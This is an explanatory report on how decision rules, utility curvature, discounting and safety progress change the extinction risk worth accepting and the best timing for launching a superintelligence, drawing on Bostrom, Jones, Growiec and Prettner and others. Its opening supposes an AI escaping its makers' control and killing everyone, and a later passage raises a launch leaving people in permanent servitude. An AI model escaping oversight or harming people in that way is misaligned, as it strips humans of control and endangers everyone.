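# Risk aversion and extinction: how the rule for weighing catastrophe changes the choice between speed and safety in AI development

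## What is being chosen, and how can a rule weigh extinction?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It could speed up medical research enough to cure most diseases and reverse ageing, and make the world much richer. It could also escape its makers' control and kill everyone. Building one is therefore a gamble, and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has several rules for comparing gambles. Two people who agree on the odds and the stakes can reach opposite decisions if they follow different rules, and their disagreement can be very large when one possible outcome is as bad as human extinction.

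The options are to launch a superintelligence now, to launch it later after more work on safety, or never to launch it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes a single launch because that makes the trade-offs easier to see. He concedes that real deployment may be gradual, but expects the same trade-offs to apply in messier cases. Few people truly defend never launching. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty with no end date, but on Bostrom's reading even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Never launching is still worth including because it gives the simplest standard for judging a launch.

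Researchers use the term "existential catastrophe" for extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples in which people survive: a ruined environment that leaves humanity foraging permanently, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. The arithmetic below covers only extinction, which is easier to quantify.

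### Why "never" is not free of risk

Bostrom argues that both developing AI and forgoing it put lives at risk. He compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the patient runs a small risk of a fatal attack every day, and the small risks add up. People alive today are in much the same position, he argues, because disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 of them a day. He prefers this comparison to the one some critics of AI development make with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is unharmed.

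Humanity as a whole also faces dangers, but the estimates are much less certain. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year. The risks that people create are probably larger, and some are rising while others are falling. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had grown since Russia invaded Ukraine. He thought COVID-19 had exposed weak global institutions but had also spurred the development of vaccines.

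Dangers of this sort are state risks, which build up with each year that humanity spends in a given condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. If the yearly hazard is a constant h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). If, purely for illustration, all hazards other than AI come to 0.1 percent a year, the chance of extinction from these hazards is about 5 percent over fifty years and 9.5 percent over a century, and it keeps rising towards certainty.

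Trammell and Aschenbrenner press this last point with a model in which a civilisation that stops developing technology keeps its current hazard for ever, so it cannot survive in the long run. In a later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they criticise a growing literature in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". Their argument is weaker against "never" than it may seem, because their model freezes all technology, whereas a world that never builds superintelligence could still improve its vaccines. And for anyone who cares mainly about the next fifty years, the relevant risk is 5 percent on the illustrative figure, far from the certain extinction their model implies in the long run.

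Launching brings a transition risk, which some papers call step risk. This danger comes from taking a step and doesn't depend on how long the step takes. Russian roulette involves only transition risk, while the heart patient must weigh the transition risk of the operation against the state risk of the disease.

Postponing a dangerous step does not by itself make it safer. If a new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, as in one case Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider, running it in a different year does not change that chance. Delay is attractive only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) formalizes this using the cumulative hazard H, the total danger along the way, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−H). If safety research achieves nothing during a pause, H rises by the number of months paused times the monthly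 hazard. Twelve months at 0.1 percent a month would add 0.012 to H, or roughly 1.2 percentage points of catastrophe risk when H is small. The pause is worth taking if the research reduces the hazard of later development by more than the pause adds.

In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the value of an extra month of delay first rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive, so better research does not always strengthen the case for waiting. A plausible explanation is that there is no reason to wait if research is useless, while very fast research soon leaves little danger for another month to remove.

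### The running example

To compare the options, a chooser needs a number for how good each outcome is, called its utility. In this report, extinction has a utility of 0, life without superintelligence has a utility of 1, and a successful launch has a utility of G, the success ratio. The 0 and the 1 are a convention, like the zero point and degree size of a thermometer, but the size of G is a judgement about how much better life would become after a successful launch.

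The standard rule is expected utility. Multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. If a launch causes extinction with probability p, its expected utility is

(1 − p) × G + p × 0 = (1 − p)G.

Not launching is worth 1. Launching is therefore better when (1 − p)G is greater than 1, which means when p is less than 1 − 1/G. This threshold is the break-even extinction probability:

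p* = 1 − 1/G.

The break-even is 50 percent if success would make life twice as good (G = 2), and about 97 percent if it would make life 35 times as good (G = 35). The figure of 35 comes from Bostrom, who compares a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch with 40 years otherwise.

| Success ratio G | Break-even p* |
|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 35 | 97% |
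| 70 | 99% |

The threshold is most sensitive to G when G is small. Raising G from 1.25 to 2 adds thirty percentage points to the acceptable risk, while doubling it from 35 to 70 adds less than two. People who already expect an enormous benefit therefore have little reason to argue about its exact size, unlike people who expect a modest one.

The value of 1 assigned to life without superintelligence has to include the state risks above. Suppose G is 2 if the world without superintelligence is safe, but that world actually has a 10 percent chance of ending anyway. Going on as before is then worth 0.9, so the success ratio rises to 2/0.9, or about 2.2, and the break-even rises from 50 to 55 percent. Counting state risk makes a launch look better, though only slightly in this example.

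G also depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, as used here, only people who already exist count, so what matters is how a launch would change the length and quality of their lives. On the impersonal view, possible future people count as well. Extinction then prevents every later generation from existing, but continuing without superintelligence may already be worth a great deal, because those generations may still get to live. Switching from one view to the other can therefore change G greatly, even if no factual belief changes.

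### Four things people call risk aversion

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them at once on tails. They might refuse even if heads also paid $10,000. If every year of life has the same value, the flip exactly breaks even (G = 2, p = 50 percent), so the added money should make it worth taking. People usually call this refusal risk aversion, but the term covers several different attitudes.

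The person may care less about the later years. Ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live thirty than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Curvature, written γ and called relative risk aversion by economists, measures how quickly the extra utility of more years, or more consumption, falls as a person has more of them. If utility grows with the square root of the years, γ is 0.5. Twice the years are then worth only 1.41 times as much, and the break-even risk for the coin flip drops from 50 to 29 percent. For 35 times the years, it drops from 97 to 83 percent. The person still follows expected utility but places less value on the extra years.

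A different person might value every year equally and still give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. If this person treats the 50 percent chance of death as if it were 70 percent, the flip is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, well below the 1 they get by declining. The philosopher Lara Buchak formalized this attitude as risk-weighted expected utility, a rule in which a function of the probabilities sets the weights.

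Maximin is a more extreme rule. The chooser compares only the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A launch could end in extinction, which has a utility of 0. If "never" guaranteed a utility of 1, someone following maximin would refuse to launch whether the risk of extinction was one in two or one in a billion, however large G was.

Finally, people may dislike not knowing the odds. The coin flip leaves this attitude out because its odds are known, unlike those of superintelligence. Decision theorists speak of ambiguity when nobody can defend a single probability, only a range or none at all. Suppose we can say only that the risk of extinction lies between 10 and 70 percent. With G = 2, launching is a good bet at the bottom of the range and a bad one at the top, so we can't use expected utility to decide until somebody picks a number.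 A person averse to ambiguity will give more weight to the top of the range.

Curvature, extra weight on bad outcomes and maximin can each explain why someone turns down the coin flip, so the refusal alone does not show which attitude the person has. Their response to a larger prize might. Someone with the square-root utility above would take the flip if heads multiplied their remaining years by more than four, while a follower of maximin would turn it down at any multiple. People's risk aversion therefore does not show that they would oppose a launch however large the promised benefits.

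### The Faust parameter

In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

This is an informal version of p*, with existential catastrophe in place of extinction and knowledge as the only benefit. If Aaronson were following expected utility, 0.02 would imply a G of about 1.02, meaning he would value all those answers at roughly 2 percent of the value of humanity continuing without them. But he may not be following expected utility. Someone who valued the answers far more could also arrive at 0.02 by giving catastrophe much more weight than expected utility does. A person who also counted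 long life and wealth among the benefits would presumably accept more risk.

Some readers took the 0.02 for a forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Aaronson put the probability of an AI catastrophe at "merely" 2 percent, though Aaronson had not given a probability. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson distinguished the 0.02 from his actual forecast, which was also around 2 percent. The forecast covered only the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought an existential catastrophe of some kind in the coming century was much more likely than that, and had thought so even before AI. He also gave the AI race a similar, perhaps higher, chance of playing a central role in saving humanity, and he favoured proceeding with extreme caution.

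The Faust parameter measures how much risk a person would tolerate, and a forecast measures how much risk they think there is. Deciding whether to accept the bargain requires both. One commenter on the first post used them correctly when he took Aaronson's 0.02 as given but objected that nobody could reasonably put the actual danger below about 0.3. If he was right, Aaronson's own threshold would rule out the bargain.

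Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about launching. Suppose both put the risk of extinction at 30 percent and both follow expected utility. One thinks success would make life twice as good, which gives a break-even risk of 50 percent, and launches. The other thinks it would make life a quarter better, which gives a break-even risk of 20 percent, and refuses. Even if they agreed on G, they could disagree about launching if one of them used maximin instead. People can also disagree about the risk and make the same choice. With G = 2, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent would both launch under expected utility.

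## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

The break-even formula needs a value for G, which most people would struggle to name. Economists can estimate it from how much governments choose to spend on lowering small risks of death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) used such figures in *The A.I. Dilemma* to work out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for much faster growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

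Jones's planner follows expected utility and gives extinction no extra weight, so any caution comes from curvature, the falling value of extra consumption.

### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI before shutting it down. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Each year carries an extinction hazard δ, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive as soon as society chooses T. If humanity survives, people consume the higher amount for ever.

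Let u(c) be the utility of a year lived at consumption c, with extinction at 0. Expected utility is then proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI a little longer raises utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar. It also puts u(c) at risk at the rate δ. Society should stop when the gain has fallen to the level of the loss, g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c), which rearranges to

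v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The quantity v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c expresses that amount as a multiple of annual consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from a standard value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

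Suppose the AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and the hazard is 1 percent a year. The first year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption, a gain of 0.1 on this scale. It also carries a 1 percent risk of losing something worth 6, an expected loss of 0.06, so society should switch the AI on. If the hazard is 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.12 and society should never switch it on.

At a 1 percent hazard, when to stop depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer. With log utility (γ = 1), u(c) = ū + log c, where the constant ū sets how much better life is than death. Since u′(c) = 1/c, v(c) is also ū + log c. If today's consumption is 1, its log is zero, so ū must be 6 to match the American figure. The AI should run until 6 + log c = 10, which gives c = e⁴, or about 55. Reaching that level at 10 percent growth takes 40 years, and the probability of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4),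 or about 33 percent.

A 55-fold rise in consumption is roughly as large as the gap Jones cites between the United States and the poorest countries. The one-in-three risk is still startling, and this planner would tolerate more. The planner stops there because another year of AI would no longer be worth the added risk. By then utility has risen from 6 to 10, so G is about 1.67 and the break-even risk is 40 percent. If the only choice were between never using the AI and running it for 94 years, the planner would narrowly prefer to run it, with a 61 percent chance of extinction.

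None of these numbers is a forecast, and Jones describes his two hazard rates as "completely made up". With log utility, the best choice in his model is 40 years of AI at a hazard rate of 1 percent and none at 2 percent, so anyone who thinks both rates are plausible can't get a firm recommendation from it.

### Why infinite wealth may be worth little

A more curved utility function changes the answer even if the hazard stays at 1 percent. For γ above 1, Jones uses u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ). With γ = 2 this becomes ū − 1/c, and matching v = 6 today requires ū = 7. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption rises by only 57 percent.

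| Curvature γ | Consumption at shut-off (today = 1) | Years of AI | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Under the same formula, poorer people are more willing to risk extinction for growth. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 instead of 6. That person would accept a 2 percent hazard for a while in exchange for 10 percent growth, while the average American would not accept it at all.

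The formula for γ = 2 also puts a ceiling on utility. Today's utility is 7 − 1 = 6. As consumption rises, the 1/c term shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches 7. Infinite wealth would therefore make life at most one sixth better than it is now. In the running example, this limits G to 1.17 and the break-even risk to 14 percent. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the break-even risk is limited to about 8 percent.

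Utility has no upper bound when γ is 1 (log utility) or less, so a planner with such a γ would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication "unappealing" and notes that much of economics works with γ above 1. His reaction is reasonable, but it means using an intuition about extinction to help choose the utility function that is supposed to guide choices about extinction.

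### A single gamble

Danger is a state risk in Jones's first model and a transition risk in the second, where society either adopts the AI and faces one immediate chance of extinction, or never adopts it. The second model is close to the running example, and the cutoff Jones calculates from it is the break-even probability p*.

In this version, consumption grows at 2 percent a year even without AI. A successful launch either raises growth to 10 percent or produces an immediate singularity, defined here as infinite consumption. Mortality is 1 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Mortality and the planner's discounting of the future together reduce the weight on later utility by 2 percent a year.

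When γ = 2, living at the utility ceiling of 7 for ever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Actual utility falls short of the ceiling by 1/c, which shrinks as consumption grows. Without AI, the total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, leaving 325. With 10 percent growth, it is 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, leaving about 342. G is therefore only 1.05, and the cutoff is 4.9 percent. A singularity removes the shortfall, but 350 is only 7.7 percent more than 325, so the cutoff rises to 7.1 percent.

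Ordinary growth is a large part of why these cutoffs are so low. If consumption without AI stayed at today's level forever, the cutoff for a singularity would be 14 percent. Growth of 2 percent a year halves that, because people would get much of the benefit anyway by waiting.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
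| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones's table shows no values of γ between almost 1 and 2, where many economists would put it. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), gives a measured value of about 1.5. With that value, Jones's equation yields cutoffs of about 10 percent for fast growth and 17 percent for a singularity, more than twice the cutoffs for γ = 2. Whether a 7 percent risk is acceptable can therefore depend on which estimate of γ is used, even within the ordinary range.

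### Longer lives count for more than wealth

Halving mortality has a far larger effect than raising growth. Jones (2025) explained the intuition in slides from November: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone." People with high living standards gain more from extra years of life than from extra goods.

In the model, halving mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy to 200 years and lowers the discount rate on future utility from 2 to 1.5 percent a year. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the value of a successful launch rises from about 342 to 458, which makes G about 1.4 and the cutoff 29 percent. Nearly all of that cutoff comes from the longer lives. If AI halved mortality and did nothing for growth, the cutoff would still be about 26 percent.

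Jones's explanation is that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility. Dying of cancer and dying because of AI also both take away a person's remaining years, so the two risks can be compared directly. The curvature of the utility function therefore matters much less when the benefits include longer lives, and the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are almost the same.

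This result relies on a comparison that favors AI. Jones assumes that without AI, ordinary growth would continue but mortality would stay at 1 percent forever. If medicine would have achieved half of the same mortality reduction without AI, the 29 percent cutoff would fall to about 18 percent, which is still well above the 4.9 percent that growth alone justifies.

Jones also holds the birth rate fixed and adds up the utility of everyone alive, so lower mortality means a larger population. His formula values longer lives and additional people equally. harsimony tested how much this matters by supposing that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The planner accepted a 52 percent risk when additional people were valued in full, but only 8 percent when their value diminished sharply. The lower figure is close to what Jones finds for infinite consumption with no change in mortality.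 The 29 percent may therefore not suit a reader who wants to count only longer lives for existing people. Jones's cutoffs also change greatly when the planner discounts the future less.

### How much better is life than death?

Growiec and Prettner (2026) give a much more cautious answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, and ask what risk of extinction a planner would accept if such AI took control of the economy. In their main example, growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent. With log utility, the planner accepts up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. With γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 percent. With γ = 2, it is roughly one in 87,000.

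Jones's method gives a much less steep fall because the two papers differ in how much better they take present life to be than death. Both set the utility of death at zero by convention, but the gap between death and present life is a substantive judgement. Jones adjusts ū for each value of γ so that a year of life is always worth six years' consumption today. Changing γ then affects only how much people gain from becoming richer.

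Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level of consumption. Their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. If average consumption is $40,000 a year, a person would have to live on less than a dollar a year before life was no better than death. With log utility, a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption, not far from Jones's 6. With γ = 1.5, it is worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $17 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones takes from American practice.

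Few people behave as if a year of their lives were worth $17 million. If v is 6 and the rest of the example is unchanged, the threshold for γ = 1.5 rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The finding that a planner should reject almost any risk therefore depends heavily on the subsistence assumption. The weaker finding, that the acceptable risk falls as curvature rises, holds in both papers.

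Regulators use the American figure to value small reductions in individual risk, and nobody knows whether it also applies to a large chance of everyone dying. The cutoffs are fairly sensitive to it. For a singularity with γ = 2, doubling v to 12 lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.8 percent, and halving it to 3 raises the cutoff to 12.5 percent. Setting the value of extinction at zero also leaves out futures worse than extinction, and a launch would be less attractive if such futures were likely.

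Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that in this type of utility function, γ determines both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much risk they will take. This is a further difficulty because people's willingness to save for retirement may be a poor guide to how much risk of human extinction they would accept.

Their paper also considers a case that Jones's single gamble leaves out, in which an AI seems safe at first but causes extinction later. With γ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over, or at least 42 years after with log utility. At a 3 percent discount rate, a loss 196 years away counts about 0.28 percent as much as the same loss today, so the planner treats certain extinction then like a 0.28 percent risk now.

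### Paying to lower the risk

A society that has already decided to build advanced AI can still spend money on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts by comparing this spending to the response to COVID-19, when the United States, faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, gave up about 4 percent of its GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

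The amount to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's baseline, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable risk. The planner has γ = 2, cares only about people now alive, and increases spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the lives another dollar would save.

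In the model, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives results between 5.9 percent, when money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent, when the planner also counts one future generation. Jones then ran ten million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent along with other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was zero in about a third of runs, typically because the risk was small or the spending ineffective, and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of runs.

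These figures seem inconsistent with the value of life they assume. GDP is about $85,000 a person, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. The spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations in the March 2025 version appear to count ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost. If so, the corrected baseline would justify spending 15.8 percent at an initial risk of about 10 percent, and nothing at a risk of 1 percent.

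The simpler calculation from the value of life still holds despite this problem. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 a person, and it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. That would mean removing about a twelfth of the risk if it were 1 percent, but less than a hundredth if it were 10 percent. The first projects that a safety budget pays for might well achieve this, though nobody has measured whether they would. In the published chapter, Jones repeats that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he could not say exactly how much spending would be right.

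Growiec and Prettner instead measure how much consumption people would give up to eliminate the risk with certainty. They use log utility here because it gives lower answers than a more curved utility function would. In their example with 30 percent growth, the planner would sacrifice 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance fifty years later, the planner would still sacrifice about 25 percent.

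Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption is growing explosively. People would be left with an eighth of what they would otherwise have had, but at 30 percent growth, consumption multiplies eightfold in about seven years, so they would reach each level of consumption about seven years later. The sacrifice would be severe in the first few years and barely noticeable after a few decades. The figure is not a recommended safety budget, since no known programme can remove the risk at any price.

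### If waiting makes AI safer

Jones's cutoffs come from comparing launching now with never launching. He acknowledges that investing in safety could lower the risk, in which case it may be best to delay until the risk cannot be reduced further. His calculations would apply from that point on. A launch that passes his test today may therefore be a mistake if launching later would be better.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to the first model, assuming 30 percent growth with AI, 2 percent without it, and a hazard of 1 percent a year. A six-month pause reduced the later yearly hazard by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause's effect on the value of the future ranged from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. Pausing helped only when curvature was low and the planner either discounted little or got the larger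 safety improvement.

The less risk-averse planner gains more from a pause, probably because that planner intends to use the AI for longer. With 30 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, a planner with log utility who follows Jones's stopping rule runs the AI for 80 years, while one with γ = 2 stops after five. A lower yearly hazard is worth much more to someone who will face it for 80 years. Houlden also tried to find the best length of pause, but a coding error affected those results. His August 2025 correction includes some non-zero pauses that were missing from the original table.

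The second model can also include the option of waiting. Suppose γ = 2, growth is 10 percent, mortality doesn't change, and launching today carries a 4 percent risk of extinction. That risk is below the 4.9 percent cutoff, so launching now is better than never launching, with a value of 328 compared with 325. But if ten years of safety work would cut the risk to 1 percent, waiting is worth 333, more than either alternative. The ten-year wait would be justified if it cut the risk to below about 2.9 percent.

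Launching now becomes the better choice if a successful launch would also halve mortality. Launching now at a 4 percent risk is then worth about 440. Waiting ten years is worth about 431, even if it removes the risk completely, because people go on dying at the old rate in the meantime. A ten-year pause that removed all the risk would be better than launching now only if today's risk were above about 5.8 percent.

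## How long should people now alive want to wait?

In the last example, waiting was harmful because people went on dying at the old rate. Bostrom bases his whole analysis on that harm. He leaves out consumption and asks which launch date would give people now alive the most expected years of life.

The 97 percent break-even comes from his first model, which compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 more years to live, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, and dividing that by 40 gives a success ratio G of 35. If life after the launch were also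 twice as good, the break-even would rise from about 97 to 98.6 percent. The length of the extra life matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even would drop to 33 percent.

### The patient and the surgeon

In Bostrom's argument, the comparison with heart surgery illustrates both the danger of "never" and the possible benefit of waiting. A patient can put off an operation in the hope of a more skilful surgeon, and how long to wait depends on how fast surgery is improving and how ill the patient is. A comparison with Russian roulette would leave this out, because the player gains nothing by waiting.

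The comparison with surgery fits less well when the operation fails. A patient who dies in surgery leaves children and friends behind, whereas a failed launch kills them too and ends any chance of later generations. Bostrom leaves those generations out on purpose, taking the person-affecting view throughout and leaving the impersonal one for future work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation, how alien civilisations might matter and whether digital minds have moral status, though he thinks they are important. The worst outcome in his model is zero further years of life, so it also leaves out futures worse than death. One reader on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objected that a badly handled launch could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude.

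### When another year stops paying

The timing problem is easiest to see if people care only about living to see a successful launch. Let h be the yearly hazard they face before the launch, and let s(t) be the chance that a launch at time t succeeds. The chance of surviving until t and then succeeding is

e^(−ht) × s(t).

Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until then and raises the chance of success, s(t). The product of the two stops growing when s′(t)/s(t) = h, where s′(t) is the rate at which the chance of success rises and h is the background risk of death per unit time. People should therefore wait as long as the proportional growth rate of the chance of success is greater than h. Bostrom notes this condition in his summary of earlier work on timing.

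Suppose a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk is 50 percent, the work raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent. People with 40 years left die at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year, so the wait is well worth it. If the risk is 20 percent, the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 percent. That relative gain of 2.5 percent is about the same as the loss from deaths, so it is nearly time to launch. At a risk of 5 percent, success becomes only about half a percent more likely, and waiting loses more lives than it saves.

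The length of the wait depends heavily on whose hazard h is. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would use the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk were 0.1 percent, as in the earlier illustration, they would wait until the launch risk had fallen below 1 percent.

Bostrom's own model also counts the years people enjoy before the launch. He writes m₀ for the death rate before it (1/40) and m₁ for the rate after a success (1/1,400). The risk of a launch at time t is p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is today's risk and r is the speed of safety progress. Expected remaining years are then

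(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and this threshold is 18.6 percent. A world that starts at 20 percent gets there in eight months, and a world that starts at 50 percent takes a little over nine years. These are some of the delays Bostrom calculates:

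| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model pointed out the error in Bostrom's table, and the formula does give 31.4.

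Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, as in the model of prizes and shared hazard described earlier. The long waits come at intermediate rates of progress. If the starting risk is 80 percent, the formula gives its longest delay, about 20 years, when safety work removes 2 to 3 percent of the risk each year.

A short delay in the table can still end in a dangerous launch. If the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay for people now alive is 14 years, and the launch then has a 69 percent chance of killing everyone. Waiting longer would do them more harm than good.

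### Discounting and better lives

In the calculations so far, a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 percent a year. This rate reflects only impatience, because the model accounts separately for the chance of dying first. At that rate, a year of life thirty years away counts about 40 percent as much as a year now.

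In the simple comparison, discounting at 3 percent makes a life expectancy of 1,400 years worth about 33 years and one of 40 years worth about 18. The success ratio G drops from 35 to 1.8, and the break-even risk drops from 97 to 44 percent, much closer to the 29 percent risk that Jones's planner accepted for halved mortality.

Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. This is right when safety work is fast, since discounting hardly changes the delays if the risk halves every year. The conclusion is less convincing when the work is slow. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the optimal wait is zero without discounting and 29 years with it. If safety work achieves nothing and the risk stays at 50 percent, it is best under discounting never to launch.

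If a year after the launch is twice as good as a year before it, the discounted break-even instead rises to 72 percent. The table below shows how the delays change as Bostrom adds assumptions row by row, with safety work removing 10 percent of the risk each year. The last row uses a curvature of γ = 0.26.

| Assumptions | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
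| Plus 3% discounting | now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good | now | now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus curvature | now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Assuming an even better future has a limited effect. At these rates, even an infinitely good life after the launch would not justify launching at once if the risk were above 34 percent. A better future makes it more important to survive the launch, so people who expect a wonderful one have good reason to wait for the risk to fall.

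A higher discount rate can also either lengthen or shorten the wait. For a starting risk of 50 percent, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after the launch is longer but no better, and shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if that life is twice as good. Impatient people care less about the distant years of a long life, which makes them willing to wait longer, but they also want a better life to start sooner.

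### Fast to the capability, then a pause

In a later model, Bostrom drops the unrealistic assumption that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess at its design. Once they have it, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. He therefore expects a burst of progress just after developers build the system and before they deploy it, followed by diminishing returns.

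In his model of this burst, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the capability arrives, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. If the capability existed today and the five-year stage ran at 5 percent, the best choice would be no pause for a starting risk of 1 percent, a pause of about four months for 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent.

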